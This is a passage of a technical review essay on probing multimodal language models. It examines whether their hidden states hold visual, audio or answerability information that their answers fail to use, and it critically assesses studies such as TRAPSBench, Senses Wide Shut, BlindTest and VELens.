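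Billa also removed directions along which a model's speech or image vectors vary much more than text vectors do. In Qwen2-Audio, removing five such directions, which held 97.6% of the variation, slightly improved the decoder's predictions. Removing five text-like directions, which held 1.8% of the variation, made them worse. In a vision model whose encoder had no training on text, removing 53 non-text directions reduced the prediction error by 11.1%. Removing 53 random directions reduced it by 5.1%, so part of the benefit wasn't specific to non-text information.

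The best evidence for Billa's argument comes from emotion recognition. Ultravox named the speaker's emotion correctly in 17.3% of 1,002 recordings, about chance for six options, while a probe on its last layer scored 55.7%. After Billa trained a small set of weights added to the decoder on labelled emotions, the model's answers reached 61.8% and the probe 63.2%. The original decoder evidently preserved information about emotion that it didn't use in its answers. However, the probe used an average over all token positions, so that information may never have reached the last token.

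## Do models register which evidence is relevant, missing or contradictory?

To answer a question from several inputs, a model has to identify the relevant parts and detect missing or contradictory information. In the hallway example, Nora's green coat is relevant, but her brother's bicycle isn't. If an open door hid all three hooks, the evidence would be missing. If the user asked about Nora's red coat and the photograph showed no red coat, the question would contradict the photograph. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

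### Attention to the right part of an image

The usefulness probe in *Compose and Fuse* was only moderately accurate at telling needed facts from distractors. The results of two single-image studies are more encouraging, because models attended to the right part of the image even when they answered incorrectly.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention four models gave to each part of a photograph as they began to answer a question about it. The questions came from TextVQA, a benchmark about writing in photographs, and boxes marked where the answers appeared. To correct for areas that always attract attention, the researchers divided each part's attention by the attention it received when the prompt asked only for a general description. In all four models, the marked box received more attention in most layers than other boxes of the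 same size did on average. The difference was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same in newer models, using images on which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In six models, attention averaged over the best tenth of each model's layers separated evidence patches from other patches with an AUC of 0.79–0.85.

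Both studies compare the right region with the rest of the image. Much of a photograph couldn't answer any question, so a model would do well if it looked at all the writing whenever a question was about writing. Liu and colleagues' test is harder in this respect because it includes receipts and scanned documents. A stricter test of relevance would compare the sign that the question asks about with other signs in the same photograph.

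The two groups also draw opposite conclusions about why the answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues think the models find the right spot but can't make out small details. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.7% when the answer filled at least 5% of the photograph and 39.4% when it filled less than 0.5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the right area to the input raised the second figure to 70.0%. An area of 0.5% covers fewer than three of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens. The model could attend strongly to those tokens and still be unable to read a word that the encoder didn't capture.

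Liu and colleagues instead think that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. They darkened the parts of each image that had received little attention and asked the question again. Darkening adds no detail to an image, yet the four models whose own attention determined what was darkened gained 4.6–6.5 percentage points. Telling models to look at the evidence changed their scores by less than a point. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, 11.1 points, but this is weak evidence about what it had perceived, because the researchers used the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, to choose which parts of its images to darken.

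Even when darkening the background based on a model's own attention improves its answers, this doesn't prove that the model had already encoded the right answer, because the darkening also changes the encoder's vectors for the evidence. A given error could occur whether or not the model had encoded the answer.

### Scoring each token against the response

*Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* introduces a measure that also covers audio and video, called token-level modality alignment (TMA). For each input token, it compares the token's hidden state $h_j$ in the last layer with the hidden state $r_k$ of every token in the model's response, and keeps the highest cosine similarity:

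$$\mathrm{TMA}_j = \max_k \cos(h_j, r_k).$$

To check whether the score identifies tokens that affect the answer, the researchers divided each input's image and audio tokens into low-, middle- and high-scoring groups. They set the hidden states of one group to zero at every layer and generated a new response. Removing the high-scoring tokens harmed answers most but had little effect on the models' descriptions of the same inputs. The researchers conclude that models retain information that they can't easily express in an answer. However, a description passed their test if it mentioned just one key element of the reference description, so it could pass even if it had lost a lot of information.

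TMA is also a poor guide to relevance, because it compares the input with whatever the model wrote. If a distractor led the model to a wrong answer, the distractor's tokens could score highly. When the researchers inserted text unrelated to the question, it generally scored higher than the audio and video. They warn in an appendix that a high score for an irrelevant modality can reflect a generic preference for that modality and isn't evidence of grounding.

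### When the evidence is missing

A model that recognizes missing evidence should decline to answer. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested this in *TRAPSBench* with 1,404 pairs of cases from a physics simulator. In each pair, one case is answerable and the other has a single change that makes the question unanswerable.

| Type | What makes the question unanswerable | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A wall hides the outcome | 202 |
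| Chaotic | The video stops before an unpredictable outcome, such as how a die lands | 500 |
| Ill-posed occlusion | Same video, but the question asks for a detail that no one could observe in it | 202 |
| Ill-posed chaotic | Same video, but the question has a false premise, such as a ball colour that doesn't exist | 500 |

If $A$ is a model's accuracy on answerable cases, $R$ the share of unanswerable cases where it abstains and $F$ the share of answerable cases where it wrongly abstains, its score is

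$$A \times \max(0, R-F).$$

A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 16 models, averaging only 0.292 across the four types.

Part of the problem is that models answer by default. When instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 83% of unanswerable cases, up from 30%. Its wrong abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. The models also detected faulty questions more easily than missing visual evidence. Without the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 54.6% of the ill-posed chaotic cases but on only 6.5% of the chaotic videos.

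Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on hidden states to distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases. A probe trained and tested on occlusion might only learn to recognize a wall, so they tested each probe on a type of unanswerable case it wasn't trained on. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column covers only the unanswerable cases the model answered instead of abstaining, together with their answerable counterparts.

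| Training cases | Test cases | AUC, all cases | AUC, model failed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Chaotic | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| Chaotic | Occlusion | 0.882 | 0.866 |
| Chaotic | Ill-posed chaotic | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Occlusion | Ill-posed chaotic | 0.913 | 0.866 |
| Ill-posed chaotic | Ill-posed occlusion | 0.573 | 0.507 |

The last column shows that a probe can often detect that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it confidently. In a sample of about 100 such answers from each of six models, 87–99% described things the video didn't show.

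These AUCs are somewhat too high, because each comes from whichever of the model's 37 layers did best on the test cases. Even the inflated AUC for the last pairing is close to chance, so the signal isn't shared by all kinds of unanswerable questions.

Pramono and colleagues also tested Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-Video-7B, and report that the signal largely survives in the cases where models failed to abstain. This is true of LLaVA-Video, whose average AUC over all 12 pairings falls from 0.80 to 0.79, and of Qwen3-VL, whose average falls from 0.79 to 0.77. But Gemma's average falls from 0.86 to 0.78, and one pairing falls from 0.885 to 0.579. Part of what the probes detected in Gemma was apparently present mainly when the model was going to abstain anyway.

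Question wording can't explain the results on the occlusion and chaotic videos, since both versions in a pair come with the same question. But the probes might be detecting general uncertainty about the answer, which a wall, a shortened video and a nonsensical question could all cause. Such a signal would still be useful for deciding when to abstain, but it would not show that the model represents which evidence is missing.

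### When a question contradicts a film

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, tested whether models notice a false claim about something they can see or hear. They wrote four questions about each of 500 film clips, which were one to five minutes long. Two of the questions contain a true description of the scene, and the other two are copies with one detail changed. For example, one question asks about the colour of a woman's dress when a man faces someone in a maroon polo shirt. The altered version says the shirt is blue. Another pair changes a string melody into a loud drumbeat.

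Every question has six options: four possible answers, one for flagging a wrong visual detail in the question, and one for flagging a wrong audio detail. The table shows results for four of the nine models.

| Model | Correct with a true premise, vision / audio | False premise rejected, vision / audio |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 / 71.4% | 6.6 / 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 / 69.0% | 16.0 / 0.6% |
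| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 / 46.6% | 72.8 / 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 / 53.8% | 94.0 / 48.6% |

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of false visual premises and 6.6% of false audio premises, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. Four never chose the audio objection. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected far more often but also objected to many true premises, which lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions.

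A model that answers "red" to the question about the dress may still have noticed the shirt. A helpful person might also ignore the slip and answer what the user evidently wanted to know. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rejection isn't the only acceptable response, but note that every prompt offered the two objections. Asking directly whether the premise was accurate didn't solve the problem either.

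The models' outputs show some sign of the conflict. In the seven models that rarely objected, the correct objection ranked second among the six options for 23.0% of questions with a false premise, compared with 15.2% of the matching questions with a true premise.

To look for a clearer signal, the researchers trained separate probes for false visual and false audio premises on the hidden state of the last token. The probes were almost perfect for Baichuan-Omni-1.5. For the other models, they were 76.5–86.0% accurate for vision and 64.9–78.8% for audio. But a classifier that used only word frequencies in the questions reached 73.4% for vision and 71.4% for audio, probably because the altered details are often less plausible in context.

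Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated which directions in the hidden states could be predicted from text features, removed those directions, and retrained the probes. In the same seven models, the probes' accuracy for vision was then 76.7–80.7%, still above that of the word-frequency classifier. Their accuracy for audio was 65.0–69.5%, below the classifier's in every case.

The remaining audio accuracy is poor evidence that the models registered any conflict. Each probe had to separate 500 questions with false premises from 1,000 with true ones, so labelling every premise true would be right 66.7% of the time. A probe could also score 66.7% by detecting only whether a question was about sound and labelling the premises of all sound questions false.

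Baichuan's probes scored 99.8% for vision and 100% for audio after the removal, which makes the method look less reliable. The signal peaked in layer 2, where the model has had little chance to compare a film with a question, so the probes more likely detected a simple difference between the two sets of prompts that the removal missed. The vision results for the other models are more believable, though word frequencies may capture a sentence's plausibility much less well than a language model does. Training the same probes on the same models without the film would be a stronger control.

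Models are clearly worse at rejecting false claims about sound. This may be partly because the audio details tend to be more abstract, such as a style of music rather than a colour, and so may be harder to check. The video can also interfere. When the researchers removed it, Qwen3-Omni rejected 14.4 percentage points more of the false audio premises.

In *C3PO*, Mukherjee and colleagues studied conflicts between inputs. Across ten models, they attributed 86–95% of failures to following one modality and ignoring the others. Wording helped here too. The models did best when an explicit disclaimer identified which evidence to distrust, such as a remark that a ruler was only illustrative. Accuracy averaged 61.6% on the task with the disclaimer, compared with 5.5% when a voice confidently gave the wrong cause for an event in a video.

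Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how evenly three models divided their attention among text, audio and images in the middle layers. In five of six comparisons, attention was more even when the model answered correctly. They suggest this may be a sign that models detect conflict, but the pattern also appeared in tasks without any conflict. To show that models detect conflict, a study would need to compare the same question with and without a contradiction, regardless of whether the model answered correctly.

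### Evidence or wording?

Wording can make probes for relevant, missing and contradictory evidence give misleading results. A relevance probe might rely on words that a fact shares with the question, such as "Nora". A probe for missing evidence might rely on the question's subject, because questions about certain subjects are usually unanswerable, and a probe for conflict might rely on implausible phrases. A probe could use any of these cues even if the model had not processed an image.

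To measure this problem, He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, audited three existing benchmarks of unanswerable questions about images. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either only the question and answer options or only the image, and trained probes on its hidden states to predict whether the question was answerable. If this prediction requires both the text and the image, neither probe should do much better than chance. The table gives each probe's average accuracy and its accuracy on the easiest category of questions.

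| Benchmark | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54.0%, 61.5% | 52.6%, 58.1% |
| MM-UPD | 90.2%, 99.8% | 54.4%, 74.7% |
| TUBench | 68.7%, 77.9% | 60.9%, 99.7% |
| VAD-R | 48.2%, 50.0% | 47.6%, 48.8% |

On MM-UPD, a probe could be 90% accurate without any information from the image. In one category of TUBench, the designers made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, so a probe could identify the unanswerable questions just by detecting blank cells, regardless of what the question asked.

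VAD-R is He and Chen's own benchmark. They generated more than 30,000 questions about unedited photographs and used a question-only probe to discard those whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. A second model then checked the remaining unanswerable questions against the photographs and accepted 926 of 4,066. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the total to 1,852. The low question-only score is partly guaranteed, since the filter and the audit both used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A different language model might find clues in the wording.

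Even on this cleaner benchmark, hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. He and Chen asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to judge whether questions were answerable, then took the difference between its average hidden states for the two kinds of question. They used this difference as a direction to classify the model's hidden states when it was just answering questions. The AUC was 0.90, almost as high as the 0.92 for hidden states from the judgment task. Answerability was therefore decodable even when the model hadn't been asked to judge it.

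The models' behaviour depended much more on the prompt. Eight open models abstained on only 11.4% of unanswerable questions when answering directly, but identified 78.0% of them when asked whether each question was answerable. For three closed models, the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%. The 94.9% figure overstates how well the closed models can judge evidence, because they also called 31.6% of the answerable questions unanswerable.

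### Making models abstain or object

If hidden states contain a warning signal that doesn't affect the answer, amplifying it might improve the answer. Pramono and colleagues calculated the average difference in hidden states between unanswerable and answerable cases of one type, then added it to the hidden states in answerable cases of another type to steer the model towards abstention. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate rose only from 0% to 1%. With the prompt that allowed it to say "I don't know", the rate rose from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the same difference in unanswerable cases reduced abstention from 67% to 32%. LLaVA-Video-7B's abstention rate on answerable cases rose from 13% to 50% even with the ordinary prompt.

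This shows that the direction influences whether the model abstains, but not that it improves the model's judgment. All the added abstentions were mistakes because the questions were answerable. Subtracting the direction made the model answer questions it should have declined. A useful method would have to intervene only when the evidence is missing.

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to this by training a small neural network to estimate from the hidden state how likely a premise was to be false. The higher its estimate, the more they raised the scores of the two objections. On average, the eight open models went from rejecting about 11% of false premises to 54%, while their accuracy on questions with true premises fell from about 65% to 52%. When the researchers limited the drop in accuracy to three percentage points, the average of the rejection rate and the accuracy rose by 9.9 points,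 compared with 15.0 without the limit.

The network improved the models' detection of false premises more than random objections would have. If the models had rejected randomly chosen questions until accuracy fell by the same amount, they would have caught only about 29% of the false premises, even if they had chosen the right objection every time. But the network received the complete hidden states, including any information about suspicious wording. Making the same adjustment with the word-frequency classifier would show how much of the improvement depended on the film.

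He and Chen retrained the model instead. Their method, Rep2Act, makes the model choose whether to answer or abstain, based on its hidden states and output scores, before it writes its reasoning. On VAD-R, the share of correct choices rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

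A model can abstain correctly without identifying what is missing. He and Chen also tested an older method that uses a probe to decide when to abstain, then has the model complete a sentence explaining why the question is unanswerable. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.3% of the time. However, only 26.0% of its responses contained a correct answer or a valid explanation of what was missing, compared with 30.0% for the unmodified model.

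The improvement also hardly transferred to other benchmarks. The smaller Rep2Act model classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with 54.2% accuracy on TUBench and 55.4% on UNK-VQA, and its AUCs were about 0.57 and 0.58. These results are close to chance, although He and Chen say that Rep2Act generalizes effectively because it did slightly better than the alternatives. The older probe method showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.91 on VAD-R and 0.57 on TUBench. The probes in *TRAPSBench* transferred better, but only between cases from the same simulator. A signal that works well within one benchmark may therefore reflect that benchmark's particular kinds of unanswerable question more than a general recognition that evidence is missing.

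## When an answer is wrong, was the needed information inside the model?

Shown a photograph of a red traffic light, a model answers that the light is green. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) use this example to ask how many such errors are representation failures, in which the model never encoded red, and how many are utilization failures, in which it encoded red but still answered "green".

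A model may name the wrong colour because its encoder didn't capture the colour or because its decoder didn't use it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so a developer who guesses the cause may spend months improving the wrong part. Retraining the decoder can help only if the encoder's output contains the colour, in which case a better encoder won't help.

### Tracing information from the encoder to the answer

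*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, seven tasks that people find trivial, such as judging whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. Four leading models of the time averaged 58%. The researchers suspected that encoders trained mostly on natural images might not capture the exact positions of shapes on a white canvas, so they probed the encoders of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5 (4.2 billion).

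For each of two tasks, the researchers averaged the vectors of all the image patches and trained a linear probe on thousands of new drawings. They did this with vectors from before and after the bridge that connects the encoder to the decoder. The table gives the results for the two models.

| Task | Probe before bridge | Probe after bridge | Models' answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings (0, 1 or 2) | 99.5%, 100% | 99.6%, 100% | 33.1%, 37.8% | 33.3% |
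| Do two circles overlap? | 99.8%, 100% | 99.7%, 100% | 73.2%, 83.6% | 50% |

On these two tasks, then, the models weren't blind. The details reached the decoder, which didn't turn them into correct answers.

The probes had one advantage over the models because they were trained on the exact task, while the models only received a question. A probe trained on circles that barely overlapped or barely missed each other was just as accurate on easier pairs, but one trained only on easy pairs did poorly on the close ones, even though the encoder was the same. A decoder that has rarely had to judge tiny gaps may also do poorly on them.

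BlindTest also provides evidence that doesn't depend on probes. The 0.5- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same encoder, but the larger one was much better at naming which letter of a word was circled in red. The smaller model's extra errors on that task therefore seem to come from its decoder.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) described a similar mismatch. According to Veikherman and colleagues, it showed that information may not affect a model's predictions even when a probe can easily recover it from the encoder's intermediate layers.

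*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also probed the decoder's output. The largest losses came when models had to name dog breeds and bird species. The table shows average accuracy over the two datasets.

| Model | Probe on encoder | Probe after bridge | Probe on decoder output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 92.8% | 92.6% | 39.3% | 16.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 92.9% | 93.3% | 44.6% | 12.5% |
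| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 90.2% | 86.1% | 30.0% | 24.5% |

The breed or species was easy to read before the decoder and hard to read after it. In Billa's experiments with speech, the decoder's last layer still held the speaker's emotion when the answer was wrong. InstructBLIP both lost information in the decoder and failed to use some that remained, since a probe on the decoder's output was right more than three times as often as the model's answers. But the probes on the decoder's output averaged over all tokens, which could have diluted information about the breed if only one token held it.

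Chandhok and colleagues blame the training data. Only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds, so the decoder had little chance to learn which visual features go with which name. A larger decoder helped. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on dogs rose from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion, while the accuracy of the probe on its encoder hardly changed. The gap between model and probe was smaller on easier tasks. LLaVA-1.5 named common objects correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a probe on its encoder. When counting up to four objects, the model was correct 81.0% of the time and the probe 93.0%.

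### Arrows that a probe can read

A model must find two nodes and the line between them to say which way an arrow points. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, using computer-drawn diagrams of five labelled nodes. Qwen3-VL-8B named the colour of a given arrow correctly 80.6% of the time, from eight options. But it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on the arrow's direction (53.9%) and on whether a path of several arrows connected two nodes (55.9%).

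The researchers trained linear probes on single tokens at each layer. In an early version, some probes reported whatever colour was in their patch without identifying the right node. Adding diagrams without the target fixed this. In the encoder, the probes could then read a node's colour and shape, mostly from patches near that node. They could read the number of nodes from almost every patch, even in the blank background. Arrow properties were hard to read from any single patch. For most properties, accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that named the target, which suggests that the decoder gathers the relevant information once the question specifies the target.

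Yoshida and colleagues conclude that arrow direction and longer paths are also decodable, so the difficulty may be in using the information. But they call information decodable if a probe does better than guessing, and for paths, the probes on the question's tokens barely did.

The layer-by-layer scores for image tokens are also inflated, because they use the best-scoring position in each set of 200 test diagrams. If 100 independent probes gave random answers to a two-way question on such a set, the best would typically score about 59%. The real probes aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but a best score a few points above 50% is still poor evidence that a model encoded anything.

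In the same tests on flowcharts, Qwen3-VL scored exactly 50.0% on both arrow direction and paths, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer. If it did, a strong preference for that answer might have hidden whatever weak information it had. The scores the model assigns to the two possible answers would show this, since they should still shift slightly towards the correct one.

Yoshida and colleagues also erased the hidden states that their probes could read. This made answers about nodes much worse than erasing the same number of states at random did. Answers about direction and paths were already so close to chance that the test could not show whether erasing the states affected them.

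### Checking each error for evidence

When a probe is right about nearly every image, as in BlindTest, it must also be right about most of the images the model gets wrong. When a probe is less accurate, the averages don't show whether this is true, because the probe and the model may fail on the same images. Veikherman and colleagues therefore checked individual errors and estimated how many were utilization failures.

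They used 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that marks where each object is and labels its properties. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" Each question listed every option (11 for colour, 15 for material and 5 for shape).

The researchers' probe, called VELens, applies the logit lens to image tokens. For the red traffic light, it works as follows:

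1. Select the image tokens inside the box that marks the traffic light.
2. At each layer, apply the model's output step to each of these tokens, which ranks the whole vocabulary.
3. Find the best-ranked variant of "red" (with or without a capital letter or a space before it), and calculate the share of the other colours' variants that rank below it.
4. Average this share over the tokens in the box to get one number for each layer.
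5. Use a logistic regression on these numbers to decide whether the object is red.

With 11 colours and four variants of each, "red" has 40 competitors. If it outranks 30 of them, its score is 0.75. Because the score depends on rank, "red" can score well even when the model gives every colour word a tiny probability. The regression receives only one number per layer, so it is less able to memorize its training data than a probe that receives thousands.

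A separate probe checks whether the model represents the object itself. Evidence counts as detected only if both the property probe and the object probe find it. The best combination used ranks for the property and attention for the object, with an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. The rank-based probes clearly beat ordinary linear probes on LLaVA, for example by 0.91 to 0.83 on shape, but the two scored nearly the same on Qwen.

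In both models, the image tokens come before the question, so VELens measures only what the model extracted from the image. A positive result doesn't show where the information was lost afterwards.

VELens detected the needed evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues take these figures as estimates of the share of utilization failures. (Elsewhere the paper gives LLaVA's figure as 86.5%, without explaining the difference.)

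### How wrong could the estimate be?

A probe can give false positives or false negatives about whether evidence is present, so Veikherman and colleagues also run it on altered photographs. One version blurs everything around the object to highlight it, and another degrades the object with noise. Neither change is supposed to alter the correct answer.

Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors that are utilization failures. Among the errors, let $D$ be the share in which the probe detects evidence in the original photograph, and $D_+$ the share in which it does so after highlighting. Let $N = 1-D$ be the share in which it finds no evidence in the original, and $N_-$ the share in which it finds none after degrading. The theorem is

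$$1-\frac{N}{N_-} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{D}{D_+}.$$

It depends on a two-part assumption that the paper calls probe dominance. When the model encoded the evidence, the probe must detect it at least as often as it does after highlighting. When the model did not encode the evidence, the probe must fail to detect it at least as often as it does after degrading.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the probe detects evidence in 80 of them. After highlighting, it detects evidence in 90, and after degrading, it finds none in 60. By assumption, the probe finds no evidence in at least 60% of the representation failures. It found none in only 20 errors, so at most 20/0.6, or 33.3, are representation failures, and at least 66.7% of the errors are utilization failures. The probe also detects evidence in at least 90% of the utilization failures. It detected evidence in 80 errors, so at most 80/0.9,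 or 88.9, are utilization failures.

The lower bounds for the real models are 77.5% (LLaVA) and 61.0% (Qwen). LLaVA's upper bound of about 95% is not very informative, because highlighting hardly changed the probe's results.

The arithmetic is sound, so the result depends on the assumption. The published figures imply that after degrading, the probe found no evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's. Nobody can measure how often the probe finds no evidence when the evidence is missing, because nobody knows which errors lack it. The next table shows how the lower bound changes with that rate.

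| Probe finds nothing when evidence is missing | Lower bound, LLaVA | Lower bound, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 83% | 67% |
| 70% | 78% | 57% |
| 50% | 69% | 40% |
| 30% | 48% | 0% |

LLaVA's result is fairly robust, because even if the probe wrongly detected evidence half the time, more than two thirds of the model's errors would be utilization failures. Qwen's result is more fragile, since at that rate most of its errors could be representation failures.

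The assumption could fail if, for example, a photograph is so dim that the encoder detects a table but not its material. The hidden states might still rank "wood" above other materials because many tables are wooden, and the probe would then find evidence of wood. Noise over the table makes the table itself harder to detect, so this false alarm would be rarer in the degraded photographs than in the original, and the lower bound would be too high. But a model that detected only a table would probably answer "wood" too, which wouldn't be an error if the table was wooden, so such cases may be uncommon among the errors. A probe that receives only the object's name would give some idea of how common they are.

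The probe's AUC doesn't resolve this worry, because the tests behind it include no known cases where the model failed to encode an object's colour. The AUC measures how well the probe distinguishes an object's labelled colour from colours the object doesn't have, and in those tests the model has usually encoded some colour.

Some of the errors may also be disagreements about wording. To reduce the number of options, the researchers merged the dataset's labels into broader groups proposed by GPT-5.6. Beige counts as white, off-white as grey, and octagonal as triangular. A model shown a stop sign and given the options round, square, curved, triangular and curly can easily miss the expected answer, "triangular". The probe was trained on the merged labels, so it could learn this convention, but the model had no access to it. Such a case would count as a utilization failure even if the model had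 encoded the sign's shape correctly. LLaVA got 39.2% of these simple questions wrong, so it would be worth having people recheck a sample of the errors.

### Directing attention to the evidence

If a model has encoded the evidence but isn't using it, directing its attention to the right part of the image should help. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by adding 2 to the attention scores between every question token and the image tokens inside the object's box. This multiplies those image tokens' weights by $e^2$, or about 7.4, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. They did this in every layer because the layer at which evidence became readable varied. In Qwen, evidence of material was strong from the early layers, while evidence of colour rose sharply near the end.

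The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had detected evidence and 12% of the others. This supports the probe, because its results predicted which errors were easier to fix. But three quarters of the supposed utilization failures remained. In those cases, the model may have already attended to the right place and failed at a later step, or the probe may have been wrong about the evidence.

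The 12% also indicates that some of the errors the probe attributed to missing evidence were utilization failures. The change affects only what the question's tokens take from the image. It doesn't alter the hidden states of the image tokens, because these come earlier in the sequence. So unless a correction was a lucky guess, the evidence was already in the image tokens and VELens missed it.

It is unclear how many corrections were luck. If a disturbance makes the model switch to another option at random, the new answer will be right one time in four for shapes and one in ten for colours. Boosting attention to another part of the photograph would show how many errors disappear by chance, but the paper reports no such comparison.

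The method also turned 4.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, or 10% with a stronger boost. If all these rates applied to LLaVA, its accuracy would rise from about 61% to 67%. The boost requires someone to mark the object first, so Veikherman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### When blurring the evidence doesn't change the answer

Another approach is to damage the evidence and see whether the answer reacts. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used automatic tools to find the part of an image that a question is about, blurred it, and measured how much the model's output changed. If $f(x)$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token for image $x$, and $x_\sigma$ is the blurred image, the visual sensitivity index is

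$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_\sigma)\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Across six models and three benchmarks, the index was below 0.05 for 40–97% of questions. The insensitive questions partly overlapped between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

Zhang then took 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive and trained a probe on each model's encoder to distinguish the blurred images from the originals. The probes were 72–79% accurate, but the models' most likely token changed on only 2–11% of the questions. Zhang subtracted the second figure from the first, got a gap of 0.66–0.71 for every model, and concluded that the encoder registers the change but the language model doesn't pass it on.

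The two numbers can't be compared directly because they have different baselines. A probe that guesses whether an image is blurred is right half the time, while an answer that never changes gives a rate of zero. Correcting for guessing lowers the probes' accuracy to 44–58%.

A more serious problem is that the probe and the model have different tasks. The probe detects the blur, while the model answers a question whose correct answer may be the same after blurring. Suppose the question is whether there is a dog in the picture, and the blurred shape is still obviously a dog. If the encoder always registered the blur and the model always kept its correct answer, Zhang's gap would be 1, larger than any in the study, even though neither had made an error.

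Much of the result also follows from how the questions were chosen. They were selected because Qwen3-VL's output had barely moved, so its most likely token could rarely have changed, and it did so on only two of the 83. For each of the other five models, the most likely token changed on five to nine questions. Those counts are more informative because these models' outputs were not used to select the questions.

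Zhang argues that the blur can't have been too weak, since the probes detected it. But the probes were 86–91% accurate on a comparison set of questions where the blur did change the outputs. The blur was evidently easier to detect in that set, so part of the difference between the two sets may come from the images.

Low sensitivity doesn't reliably come with more errors either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, the error rates were 15.0% and 25.0%, so the model did better on the least sensitive questions. It answered most of the least sensitive questions correctly on both benchmarks.

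A fairer comparison would test the probe and the model on the same question. A researcher could edit images in ways that change the correct answer, for example by turning the traffic light from red to green. The model's answer should then change, and so should the output of a probe trained to detect the light's colour. The share of edits where only the probe's output changes would show how often the model had the evidence but didn't use it. BlindTest and *Response Wide Shut?* come closer to this standard because they test their probes and models on the same questions.

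### Tasks where probes recover little

Some evidence points to the encoder rather than the decoder. Chandhok and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if one object was above, below, left or right of another. This time the models' final answers were better than the probes on the encoder and the bridge. They conclude that spatial tasks need better visual encoders, which agrees with *Eyes Wide Shut?*, a 2024 study that attributed many visual errors to encoders.

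Their own result suggests instead that the probe may have missed information that was in the features. The decoder receives the image only through the encoder and the bridge, so if its answers are better than the probe's, and the question doesn't give the answer away, the features must have contained the information. The probe's design makes such a miss likely. It received the average of all the patches, which is the same regardless of their order. An average can show that a picture contains a cat and a chair without showing which one is on the left.

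The arrows in the diagram study were similarly hard to read from single patches in the encoder. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the model may still encode such information nonlinearly or spread it over several positions.

A weak probe can miss information that an encoder holds, as tests with three-dimensional objects show. From pictures of a small object built of coloured blocks, simple probes can estimate the total number of blocks fairly well, but they almost never recover the exact number of each colour. These probes average the features of each view and are trained on about a hundred objects. Probes that can pick out individual patches and are trained on several hundred objects recover all the counts for more than half of the objects in the best case. The vision-language models built on the same encoders almost never recover all the counts. Their errors are therefore largely utilization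 failures, which the weaker probes had made look like representation failures.

For other properties of such objects, such as whether the silhouette is symmetrical, both simple probes and the models perform close to chance. The models plausibly fail to represent these properties, but a better probe might overturn that judgment too. Improving the input gives more direct evidence. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, adding an enlarged crop of the relevant area helped LLaVA-1.5 read tiny lettering. The crop also directs the model's attention, so it could help whether the encoder missed the letters or the model failed to use what the encoder had captured. Adding a crop of the same area without extra detail would separate the two effects, because it could help only if the encoder had already captured the letters.

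## Can a probe mislead, or merely repeat what the outputs show?

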